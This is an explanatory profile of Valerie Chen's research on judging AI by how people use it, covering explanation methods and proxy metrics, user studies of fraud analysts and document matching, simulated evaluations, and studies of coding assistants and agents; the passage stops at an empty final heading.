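# Valerie Chen's case for evaluating AI by how people use it

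## 2021–2022: The argument against judging explanations by proxy metrics

Valerie Chen is a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who studies how people work with AI systems. In June 2026 Chen described herself on her website as a final-year doctoral student, advised by Ameet Talwalkar, who also spends time at OpenHands, a developer of open-source coding agents. Her dissertation, *Designing AI Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, is listed in *Ph.D. Dissertations, Carnegie Mellon University* (2026). In August she still gave the university as her affiliation when she co-authored Wang, Yang and colleagues' *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026).

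Chen repeatedly argues that researchers should judge a method by whether it helps people with a concrete task. The usual alternative is a proxy metric, an easily computed score that stands in for the outcome of interest but can mislead. Chen has not set out the case in a single manifesto, so readers have to piece it together from her papers, nearly all of which are joint work. She does present the work as one theme, however. According to the abstract of her 2025 seminar at the AI Institute for Societal Decision Making (AI-SDM), *Effective Human-AI Interactions in an Evolving AI Landscape*, the first half of the talk covers explanations of model predictions, which she worked on first, and the second half covers AI "copilots", ending with what the two have in common.

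### What an explanation method computes

An explanation method reports why a model made a prediction, for example by scoring how much each input feature mattered. LIME and SHAP are widely used methods of this kind.

Suppose a bank's model estimates the risk that a loan applicant will default. The estimate is 10% for an ordinary applicant, 15% for one with only high debts, 20% for one with only missed payments, and 40% for one with both. A method in the style of SHAP divides the 30-point difference between the first and last estimates between the two features. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. Missed payments add 10 points if they come first and 25 if they come second, so their score is 17.5. High debts add 5 or 20, so their score is 12.5.

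A method in the style of LIME varies the applicant's details, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear formula to them, giving more weight to the cases closest to the real applicant. If nearly all the weight falls on the applicant and the two variants that each change one feature, the scores come to about 25 for missed payments and 20 for debts. The two sets of scores disagree, though each is correct by its own definition. Researchers can check the linear formula with local fidelity, a proxy metric that measures how closely the formula reproduces the model's outputs near the applicant. A high value shows that the formula fits, but doesn't show whether a loan officer who sees the scores will make better decisions.

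### Vague goals, and three levels of evaluation

By 2021 critics had been complaining for several years that the field did not know what its explanations were for. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that researchers often called a model interpretable without defining the word. Some wanted trust, while others wanted clues about causes or assurance of fairness, and these goals sometimes conflicted. Lipton thought they all reflected a mismatch between a model's formal objective, usually accuracy on test data, and the consequences of using it. Lipton's example is a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld the treatment that lowered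 their risk.

Krishnan (2020) argued in *Against Interpretability* that if "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, nobody can show that a technical property amounts to it. Explanations are usually a means to some other end, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and Krishnan recommended discussing those ends directly. This objection is more awkward for the field than Lipton's, because some of those ends may not need an explanation at all.

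A proposal for measuring success already existed. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations into three levels:

- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal stand-in for the quality of an explanation, such as how few features it uses, and computes it.
- Human-grounded evaluation puts people on a simplified task. Participants might see an explanation and an input, and try to predict the model's output.
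- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task, for instance doctors making diagnoses with the system's help.

Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted evaluation without people in some cases, since experiments with human participants take time, money and ethical approval. They thought proxies were suitable when earlier human experiments had validated them, when a method was still immature, or when a human experiment would be unethical. They argued that the evaluation should match the claim. A researcher who claims that a method helps doctors should test it with doctors, but reporting sparsity is enough for a claim about a better algorithm for producing sparse models. They left open which proxies suit which real applications.

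### Explanations as diagnostics

*Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) starts from that open question and takes the word "mythos" from Lipton. Its five authors, including Talwalkar, posted it as a preprint in March 2021, and that year's International Conference on Machine Learning listed it on its site. A shorter version appeared in the magazine *ACM Queue* and then in *Communications of the ACM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022).

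Chen and colleagues propose treating explanation methods the way a doctor treats diagnostic instruments. An X-ray can reveal a broken bone and a heart-rate monitor can reveal an irregular rhythm, but doctors don't expect either one to show the patient's overall health. Similarly, an explanation method should provide one specific piece of information about a model, and researchers should establish by testing what that information is good for. Until then, they count existing methods only as potential diagnostics.

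They draw up two lists to find out where the tests are missing. One contains technical objectives, the precise things that methods compute. These fall into four families, each with one objective for a single prediction and one for the model's broader behaviour, for eight in all.

| Family | What the explanation reports | Typical proxy metric |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much each input feature affected the prediction, relative to a baseline input | How far the prediction moves when the researcher alters the high-scoring features |
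| Counterfactual | A low-cost change to the input that would produce a different prediction | How often the change does alter the prediction |
| Approximation | A simple formula that mimics the model | How closely the formula matches the model, or how many cases it covers |
| Sample importance | The training examples with the most influence on the model | Success at finding corrupted training examples in a simulation |

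The other list contains what people want explanations for. Its entries are currently broad: debugging a model, gaining trust, and helping a person and a model work as a team. Chen and colleagues want researchers to break each of these down into target use cases, which are real problems defined narrowly enough to measure success. A researcher can test whether a method helps with a target use case, but usually cannot express the use case as a formula for the method to optimise. Their diagram shows a cloud between the two lists because few studies have connected a technical objective to a use case.

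The three-step workflow is meant to connect explanation methods to use cases. Researchers and the people who need the explanation work together to define a target use case, select methods that might serve it, and test whether they do.

The evaluation step depends on distinguishing faithfulness from usefulness, which Chen and colleagues say researchers often blur. Faithfulness is how well an explanation meets its technical objective of describing the model, and a proxy metric can measure it. Usefulness is how much the explanation helps a person succeed at the target use case. Chen and colleagues give several reasons why faithfulness does not establish usefulness.

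One problem with proxy metrics is that they tend to favor methods designed for the objective they measure over methods designed for something else. They can also omit what matters to the person reading the explanation. For example, a more flexible formula may match the model more closely than a linear one but be harder to understand.

People also convert one kind of explanation into another. In the loan example, suppose the bank approves anyone whose risk is below 18%. An adviser might read the SHAP-style score of 17.5 as the number of points the applicant's risk would fall if they had no missed payments, and so expect a risk of 22.5% and a refusal. But the model gives someone with high debts and no missed payments a risk of 15%, which means approval. The score was faithful to its definition, but the advice was wrong because the applicant needed a counterfactual explanation and got a feature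 attribution. Chen and colleagues warn that such conversions are common and often ad hoc.

How people use an explanation depends on their expertise, how the explanation is presented and the instructions that come with it. Chen and colleagues concede that how users get from the numbers on the screen to a final judgment "remains murky", and no metric computed on the model alone can capture that process.

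### The tennis racket example

Chen and colleagues illustrate the workflow with an imaginary team, a researcher and a data scientist who wants to debug a model that detects objects in photographs. "Debugging" is too broad to test, so the two discuss it and arrive at a narrower worry. The model may report a tennis racket because there is a person in the picture, since photographs of rackets usually include a player. Such a shortcut is called a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data and fails elsewhere. The team then limits the problem to pairs of objects that usually appear together, because when two objects seldom do, it is harder to tell whether one affects the detection of the other. The target use case is therefore to find out whether a model relies on an object that usually accompanies the one it should detect.

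Before selecting an explanation method, the team should show that ordinary diagnostics are not enough. This is hard to show, since Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which showing people the model's confidence was competitive with dedicated explanations. If ordinary diagnostics do fall short, the team considers the families of methods. It rejects approximations because a simple formula over raw pixels is unlikely to be accurate or to mean anything to a person. It prefers feature attribution, hoping that a picture of the important regions will reveal if the model depends on the player.

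The team's own method is counterfactual. It finds the patches of the image that must change for the prediction to flip from "tennis racket" to "no tennis racket". The team displays these patches as a heat map and treats it as a feature attribution, assuming that the patches that must change are also the most important ones. The team compares this method with Grad-CAM, an established method that also produces heat maps.

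The team first tests the new method's faithfulness by confirming that the presence or absence of a marked patch affects the prediction as the explanation reports. Good results here don't establish that the explanations are useful, so the team next runs a simulation. It builds some datasets in which two objects appear together and others in which they don't, so it can verify which models have learned the shortcut of using one object to predict the other. It scores each explanation by how much weight falls on the companion object and checks whether the scores match the models' actual use of the shortcut. Finally, data scientists see explanations of models whose flaws the team knows and try to identify the models that use the shortcut. The team measures each method's usefulness by how well the data scientists do with it, and can then check whether the earlier proxy metrics predicted the result.

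The worry about the racket is borne out in real photographs. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021), which shares two of the five authors, examines a model trained on COCO, a standard collection of annotated images. The model's accuracy on pictures of rackets was 86.6% when a person was present and 41.2% when nobody was. When the researchers hid the person in pictures that had both, the prediction changed 63% of the time. The paper also shows a heat map for one photograph that might lead a viewer to conclude that the model was ignoring the player. In fact, the model missed the racket once the player was gone, and reported a racket after the researchers had removed it. One photograph is little evidence of how often heat maps mislead, but it does show how an error of this kind arises. The researchers got the 63% figure by hiding objects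 and counting changed predictions across many images, so nobody had to interpret heat maps one by one. This method requires someone to have first marked the pixels belonging to each object.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports a later experiment that comes close to the human study Chen and colleagues had sketched. It describes models deliberately trained to rely on known false signals, and a blinded study of whether users could detect that reliance from explanations. It also measures false alarms by comparing the explanations of a sound model with those of a flawed one on inputs that contain the false signal. If the explanations look alike, users can't use them to tell the models apart. The conclusion that explanations may be ineffective when the false signal is unknown also suggests a limit to the racket example. The imaginary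 team already suspects the player, so its success may not carry over to the harder task of a data scientist who has no suspect.

### What proxy metrics are still good for

Chen and colleagues still see a role for proxy metrics. They recommend a faithfulness test as a first check because it takes fewer resources than a study with users. If a heat map does not reflect the model's behaviour at all, there is little point in recruiting data scientists to look at it. They also argue that once a study has linked a metric to a target use case, researchers can use it with more confidence to discard poor set-ups for that use case, though they would need new evidence to rely on it elsewhere. Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted human experiments to validate proxies first. Chen and colleagues mainly add an insistence on narrow use cases and a procedure for connecting methods to them.

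The procedure takes a lot of work because eight technical objectives, many use cases and users of differing expertise make many combinations to test. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already warned that testing methods against real applications one by one would be expensive. Chen and colleagues propose simulated evaluation partly to reduce this work, since it keeps the real task but replaces the user with an algorithm. How well it works depends on whether the algorithm uses explanations as people do, and they had no data on that.

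The paper shows by argument, without new experiments, that a faithful explanation can fail to help, so a proxy score can't be treated as proof of usefulness. It doesn't measure how often explanations fail in practice, or by how much. Chen and her collaborators took up those questions in 2022 and 2023 with studies of fraud detection and document matching, and with SimEvals, a simulated substitute for users.

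## 2022–2023: Tests of explanations with real users, and a cheaper substitute

### Fraud analysts at work

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) reports a test of whether explanations help professional analysts detect fraud at a large online retailer. Amarasinghe and Rodolfa wrote it with colleagues including Chen, Talwalkar and four researchers at Feedzai, a financial start-up.

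The retailer's model gives every transaction a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system approves most transactions below 500 and declines those above 617, and analysts review the ones in between. They can approve a transaction, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague. For some transactions in the experiment, the analysts also saw an explanation of the score, which showed the six most influential features, in red if they pushed the score towards fraud and in green if they pushed it away. The explanations came from LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees) and TreeInterpreter, which also divides a tree model's prediction among its features.

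Only three analysts were available, and all three took part. They reviewed 500 real past transactions in each of seven conditions. Two conditions were placebos, in which the "explanation" listed random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

Amarasinghe and colleagues measured decisions by Percent Dollar Regret, the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. Under their assumptions, approving a fraudulent $100 order costs the retailer $300, because it refunds the cardholder, loses the goods and risks attracting more fraud. Declining a legitimate $100 order costs $80, because some customers pay another way and most come back.

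| What the analysts saw | Percent Dollar Regret | Mean seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction details only | 9.5 | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 8.9 | 51.3 |
| Details, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 |
| Details, score and random features | 9.0 | 56.3 |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | 9.7 | 62.2 |

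None of the three methods improved on the score alone. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed analysts by a statistically significant 16 and 14 seconds or so per decision. Yet analysts who saw real explanations said they were sure of their decision over ten percentage points more often than those who saw the score alone.

The regret figures are imprecise. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, later computed 90% confidence intervals from the same experiment: 6.8% to 11.2% for the score alone, 7.8% to 11.6% for TreeSHAP and 8.7% to 14.5% for LIME. The experiment could therefore have missed a small benefit. The analysts also worked through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the comparisons. Because only three analysts took part, the results are weak evidence of how analysts elsewhere would respond.

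An earlier experiment with the same three analysts had made explanations look more useful. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) measured plain accuracy on a sample in which half the transactions were fraudulent, compared with about 15% in the later study. The analysts were right 62.0% of the time with the transaction details alone, 51.0% with the score added, and between 56.5% and 59.7% with a score and an explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues say the gain over the score alone was statistically significant and call their own conclusion drastically different. But Jesus and colleagues state in their results that the gain was not significant, so the two studies' findings on explanations differ less than the later paper suggests.

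The two experiments do differ on the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy in the earlier one and raised it in the later one, from 76.6% to 82.2%. Even then the retailer gained little, because the analysts blocked fewer legitimate orders but caught about the same share of the fraud, and missed fraud is the more expensive mistake. Accuracy was a misleading proxy for the retailer's gain, even though the analysts were experts doing their actual job.

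### Matching documents

Conference organisers who assign papers to reviewers often start from an affinity score, a model's estimate of how well a reviewer's past work fits a submission. Many find the score unhelpful on its own. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what else might help, using a simpler task as a stand-in. Participants read a summary of a news story and had three minutes to pick which of three articles it summarised. Each article came with an affinity score.

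Each participant answered 4 easy questions and 12 hard ones. In the hard questions all three articles covered the same topic and differed in small details, and always picking the highest affinity score would have been right only a third of the time, no better than chance. Kim and colleagues analysed the answers of 271 crowdworkers, whom they had assigned at random to five groups. A control group saw only the texts and scores, while the others also saw highlights in the articles:

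- The SHAP group saw the words that raised or lowered the affinity score.
- The BERTSum group saw three key sentences chosen by an automatic summariser.
- Two groups saw highlights designed for the task. For each sentence of the summary, the method marked the three most similar sentences in the article, then marked exactly matching phrases in a darker shade. One version, called Co-occurrence, measured similarity by shared wording and the other, called Semantic, by meaning.

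On hard questions, the control group was right 46.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 35.2% with SHAP and 36.7% with BERTSum, and rose to 58.6% with the Semantic highlights. These differences were all statistically significant, as was the improvement with Co-occurrence. The Semantic group was also faster than the control group, taking 32.9 seconds per hard question instead of 41.7. In every group that saw highlights, most participants said they were helpful, even in the groups that did worse because of them.

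In one question, the summary described a volcanic eruption in Chile, and only the correct article mentioned rising river levels. The task-specific highlights made that detail stand out, but the SHAP and BERTSum highlights did not. SHAP shows what mattered to the affinity model, which is poor guidance when the model is no better than chance. Presentation may also have made the SHAP highlights less useful, since the SHAP group complained most about too many highlights and Kim and colleagues had not trimmed the method's raw output.

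This study used both a proxy task and proxy users. Kim and colleagues chose them because real organisers are hard to recruit and their assignments take a long time to produce feedback. Amarasinghe and colleagues, with Chen and Talwalkar again among the authors, argue that results from such simplified settings do not carry over to real work. The proxy task may also have favoured the new highlights. To give each question one right answer, the researchers added to the summary a detail that appeared only in the correct article, and their method is good at highlighting such details. A submitted paper may have several suitable reviewers, with no single detail to settle the choice.

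In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, an essay on both projects, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) conclude that existing explanation methods "are not useful for decision-making". That claim is broad for evidence from one workplace with three analysts and one stand-in task, though they note that other groups had reached similar results. They recommend building methods for particular uses, and these methods need not explain the model. The Semantic highlights, for instance, come from comparing two texts, regardless of how the model computed its score.

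### Why people follow a wrong prediction

Accuracy figures show that people misuse explanations, but not how they misuse them. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud as they worked with a model. Half used a personal profile to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed a person's profession from a short biography.

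Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases again with the model's prediction and an explanation. For eight cases, the explanation was a set of LIME feature scores. For the other eight, it was the two most similar cases from the training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each. The researchers picked cases so that the model was right on only 10 of the 16, or 62.5%.

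| Average accuracy | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| With prediction and feature scores | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With prediction and similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Feature scores made people more likely to follow the model whether it was right or wrong. In the profession task, participants shown feature scores had answered correctly on their own in 17 cases where the model was wrong. They switched to the wrong answer in 10 of those cases. In three of the 10 they said they had little sense of the answer, in three they found the explanation convincing, and in four they disagreed with the explanation but still followed the prediction.

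Chen and colleagues identify three reasons participants rejected a prediction: they had a strong hunch about the answer, knew something about the features that contradicted the explanation, or saw a sign that the model was unreliable on this case. Feature scores interfered with hunches because the coloured words drew people's attention before they had read the text. One participant said the highlighting made them "think less". People also had to judge whether a feature deserved a precise weight, which few could do. When shown two similar cases instead, people could read the text first, and if the model had been wrong about both cases, they could easily see that it might be unreliable.

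This account fits the finding that crowdworkers trusted unhelpful highlights, but the evidence is exploratory. The sample was small, and most participants had experience with machine learning. No condition showed the prediction without an explanation, so some of the excess trust may have come from the prediction itself. This does not affect the comparison between the two kinds of explanation.

### SimEvals: a model in place of the participant

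Chen and Talwalkar concede that user studies are slow and hard to run. The fraud analysts had to take time away from their regular work, and most studies can compare only a few methods, which researchers often pick because they are popular. Their reply is the simulated user evaluation, or SimEval, which Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, introduced at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. It has three steps:

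1. The researcher builds a dataset of pairs. Each pair contains everything a study participant would see, including the explanation, and the correct answer to the question the participant would face.
2. The researcher trains a machine learning model, called the agent, to predict the answer from that information. Each candidate explanation gets its own agent.
3. The researcher tests each agent on new pairs. High accuracy means that the information contains what someone would need to answer the question.

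The bank in the earlier loan example approves anyone whose risk of default is below 18%. An adviser has to say whether an applicant with high debts and missed payments, whose risk is 40%, would be approved after clearing the missed payments. Suppose there are two types of applicant, both of whom would have a 10% risk with neither problem. High debts raise the model's risk estimate more for the second type.

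| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 40% | 40% |
| Risk with missed payments only | 20% | 30% |
| Risk with high debts only | 15% | 25% |
| SHAP-style score for missed payments | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| LIME-style score for missed payments | 25 | 15 |
| Correct answer | Approved | Refused |

The researcher trains the agents on 800 applicants and tests them on 200, half of each type. An agent that sees only the current risk can't tell the types apart, so it gives every applicant the same answer and gets 100 right. SHAP-style scores don't help, because the score for debts is also the same for both types, at 12.5. With LIME-style scores, the agent learns to answer "approved" when the score for missed payments is high, and gets all 200 right. The researcher would therefore choose the LIME-style scores for a study with real advisers.

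Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three use cases. For forward simulation, which means predicting a model's output, the human results came from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. For the other two, Chen and colleagues recruited 20 crowdworkers per condition. In the counterfactual reasoning task, participants saw a piece of furniture and its price and judged whether making it longer would raise the price. In the data-bug task, they judged whether a model had learned from faulty data, in which an average value had replaced some people's ages. The methods included Anchors, which explains a prediction with a simple rule, and GAM, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature.

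| Use case | Information shown | Agent accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
| Data bug | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
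| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| | Model prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

When an explanation gave the agents a large advantage, people also did better with it. Smaller differences between agents are a less reliable guide to how people will do. On the furniture task, agents did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse. LIME and SHAP each helped people with at least one task, which complicates the claim that existing methods are not useful. However, those tasks involved questions about the model's own behaviour, which the methods describe, while the fraud and document studies involved questions about the world.

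### The test at Feedzai

Martin and colleagues then applied SimEvals to the fraud study. For each explanation method, they trained an agent on 1,000 transactions and tested it on the 500 that the analysts had reviewed with that method. The agents' regret was 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with TreeSHAP, 10.3% with LIME and 9.7% with the score but no explanation. The confidence intervals overlapped, so no method was clearly better than giving the score without an explanation, which matches the result with analysts.

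This agreement only weakly supports SimEvals. Neither experiment found a difference, and small samples make that outcome likely whether or not agents resemble people. Martin and colleagues acknowledge the limited statistical power. The agents predicted the analysts' decisions on individual transactions no better than the retailer's original fraud model did. The test also came after the user study, so nobody has shown that a SimEval would have led the team to a better explanation.

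Martin and colleagues also used the agents to explore a new design that leaves out the full transaction. An agent that saw only the score and the six features from TreeInterpreter had regret of 7.2%, almost as good as with the transaction. With LIME, removing the transaction raised regret from 10.3% to 15.2%. Analysts might therefore save time by reading only a good short explanation, but interviews with them gave mixed support, and Martin and colleagues say the idea needs a user study.

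### What a SimEval cannot show

A model may use information that doesn't help a person. In the loan example, the agent finds the right cut-off from hundreds of solved cases, while an adviser would have to work out that subtracting the LIME-style score from the current risk gives the new risk. In the furniture study, the agent reached 99.7% with LIME, while people reached only 69.4%.

Chen and colleagues had already made that task easier for people. Participants in their pilot studies struggled when each item had three or more features, so the final version used two. After reading a fuller definition of the importance scores in the instructions, many pilot participants also wrongly assumed that a positive score for length meant a longer item would cost more. The researchers shortened the definition so that people would learn from feedback instead. An agent reads no instructions, so a SimEval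 would not have revealed either problem. A SimEval also doesn't check whether an explanation is faithful, since an explanation can misdescribe the model and still help an agent guess the answer.

For these reasons Chen and colleagues present SimEvals as a way to "inform, *not* replace" studies with people, and Chen and Talwalkar repeat the point in their essay. Even as a screen, a SimEval can reject a good candidate, because analysts may know things not in the data or the agent may fail to find information that is there. When Chen and colleagues repeated the furniture test with a different type of agent, its accuracy with LIME was 48% after 16 training examples and 99.6% after 64. A researcher who stopped at 16 would have rejected LIME, the one explanation that helped people.

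## 2024–2026: Coding assistants and agents measured with the people who use them

In 2024 Chen turned from explanations to AI coding assistants. The usual proxy metric in this field is a score on a static benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a model completes alone and that software marks automatically. HumanEval, a widely used benchmark, consists of interview-style programming problems, and a model's score is the share for which its code passes a set of tests. The score doesn't cover the work of a programmer using an assistant, who also has to explain what they want, read what comes back, and fix it or throw it away.

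### RealHumanEval

For *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar, Chen and colleagues built a website where people write code with or without an AI assistant, and used it to compare seven language models. They analysed the work of 243 people. Four fifths were computer science students, and two thirds used AI for coding at least once a week.

Each participant had 35 minutes to complete as many tasks as possible. Of the 17 tasks, some were algorithm problems, mostly from HumanEval, some involved extending or editing existing code, and others involved manipulating tables of data. A control group of 39 people had no AI. The others had either autocomplete, which suggests code at the cursor, or a chat window. CodeLlama-7b, CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 each came in an autocomplete and a chat version, and GPT-4o in chat only. The assistants had no access to the task descriptions, since a real assistant has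 no access to what the programmer has in mind.

People without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. The table's figures for time and helpfulness combine the autocomplete and chat groups.

| Model | Change in seconds per task | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Helpfulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
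| GPT-3.5 | −78 | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

GPT-4o saved 60 seconds and got a helpfulness rating of 6.9. Only the time saved with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant (p = 0.04). No group completed significantly more tasks than the control group, perhaps because the session was so short.

Models with higher benchmark scores generally saved users more time, but not in proportion to their scores. Among the chat models, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher on HumanEval than CodeLlama-7b, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster. GPT-4o users were not significantly faster than GPT-3.5 users. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that, after a certain point, higher benchmark scores may bring little practical gain.

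The study is too small to establish that. The 95% confidence interval for the 8.3% runs from −11.2% to 24.6%, so the second gain could be as large as the first. The researchers had hoped for 50 people per condition and got about 30. They also added the GPT-4o group later, without random assignment.

The assistants' effect also seemed to depend on the task. Participants with an assistant took 26.3% less time on data tasks and 17.1% less on tasks with existing code, but 11.4% more on algorithm problems. The assistants may have helped least with the kind of problem that HumanEval contains, although the researchers deliberately included some problems that GPT-3.5 could not solve alone.

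Participants' preferences predicted time saved less well than the benchmark did. CodeLlama-34b saved time and CodeLlama-7b did not, yet participants accepted fewer of the larger model's suggestions, copied from its replies slightly less often and rated it less helpful. The differences in accepting and copying were not statistically significant, so they don't show that people reliably prefer the model that saves them less time.

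Participants' comments suggest two reasons for the mismatch. More than half of those who commented on CodeLlama-34b's autocomplete complained that it ignored context, compared with about a third for CodeLlama-7b. The chat version took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. However, accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-34b stayed in people's code longer than those from CodeLlama-7b, so how long code survives may be a better signal than whether people accept it.

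### Copilot Arena

Seventeen short tasks cannot represent everyday programming, and recruiting people for every new model is slow. For *Copilot Arena*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected judgments from programmers doing their own work. They released a free extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code that shows two completions from different models, one above the other. The user presses Tab to accept the upper one or Shift+Tab to accept the lower one, or ignores both and keeps typing. Accepting a completion counts as a vote for its model. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

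To turn votes into a ranking, Chi and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength. If models A and B have strengths a and b, then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b).

DeepSeek Coder had the highest strength, 0.07, and GPT-4o mini the lowest, −0.15. By the formula, DeepSeek Coder would therefore beat GPT-4o mini in only about 55% of votes (1.073 / (1.073 + 0.861)).

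Part of the reason may be that users chose the upper completion 86% of the time. The extension randomised the order, so this habit favoured no model, but it can hide differences in quality. If users took the upper completion regardless of quality in 72% of votes and judged on merit in the rest, they would choose the upper one 86% of the time. The best model's 55% overall win rate would then mean that it won about 70% of the votes cast on merit. The true share of votes cast regardless of quality is unknown. Users took a median of six seconds to choose the upper completion, which Chi and colleagues see as a sign that they weren't just pressing the easier key.

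The ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with the coding ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. Its correlations with three static benchmarks were 0.10, −0.10 and −0.15. The comparisons covered only eight to ten models. With ten, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so even 0.62 could be due to chance. Several models in the middle of the ranking were also too close to separate.

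A plausible reason for the disagreement with benchmarks is that users were doing different work. Algorithm design made up only 18% of the sample, and users wrote in 103 programming languages. When Chi and colleagues compared votes on website and server code with votes on algorithm problems, 28 of the 90 win rates rose or fell substantially. Comparing Python with other languages produced only six such changes. Someone choosing a model for web development might therefore learn little from a benchmark of algorithm puzzles, even one that measures skill at those puzzles well.

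### GitHub Copilot against an agent

By 2025 programmers could also use coding agents, which edit files and run code over many steps. Researchers still evaluated these agents mostly on static benchmarks, a practice that Chen and others later criticised in a position paper. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, compared the agent OpenHands with GitHub Copilot, which offers autocomplete and chat. Three of the paper's four authors were affiliated with the company that develops OpenHands.

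The participants were 20 students who used Copilot regularly and had never used a coding agent. Each spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, on the same type of task. The researchers took or adapted the tasks from two agent benchmarks, choosing ones that existing agents had failed to solve alone.

Participants solved 25% of tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with OpenHands. Those who succeeded spent 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 minutes of their own time with OpenHands. Both differences were statistically significant, though only about five people succeeded with Copilot. The OpenHands tasks took 27.9 minutes including the agent's working time, so the time saved is useful only if people can do something else while they wait.

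More than half of the participants (55%) said they understood Copilot's output better than that of OpenHands, the agent, and one complained that the agent's work "seemed kind of hidden". Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the tools, and most participants did not plan to replace Copilot with OpenHands. The difference in correctness came partly from work that Copilot left to the user, such as setting up the software needed to run the code.

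### PULSE

A study of 20 people can compare two very different tools, but a developer may want to know whether a small change improves an agent. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, presented at ICML 2026, proposed a method called PULSE for such comparisons. They tested it on OpenHands with about 15,000 users and more than 36,000 sessions. The method has three steps:

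1. When the agent finishes a piece of work, the interface asks the user to rate it from one to five stars. Only about 5% of sessions received a rating, which left 1,747 rated sessions with an average of 4.07.
2. The researchers train a model to predict the rating from 15 features of a session, such as the user's tone, the number of messages and whether the agent sent code to the shared repository. Another language model labels the features that require judgment.
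3. They randomly assign sessions to two versions of the agent and estimate the difference in satisfaction from the real ratings and the predictions together.

Like a SimEval, PULSE uses a model in place of a person, but it also uses real ratings to correct the model's errors. The correction comes from prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). For each version of the agent,

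estimate = average real rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions).

The weight λ is close to zero when predictions say little about ratings. Suppose it is 0.5, and the two versions have these averages:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Predictions for the rated sessions | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Predictions for the unrated sessions | 3.6 | 3.9 |
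| Estimate | 3.9 | 4.1 |

B leads by 0.1 stars on the real ratings alone. But the predictions suggest that A's rated sessions went better than its unrated ones, so the estimate for A falls and B's lead grows to 0.2 stars. The predictor is 0.2 stars too low for both versions, but this error cancels out in the subtraction.

The correction assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. Chen and colleagues found only small differences between the two on most features, but users who gave ratings tended to send more messages. If users who don't give ratings judge the agent differently in ways the features don't capture, the method can't correct for that difference.

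### What changed users' ratings

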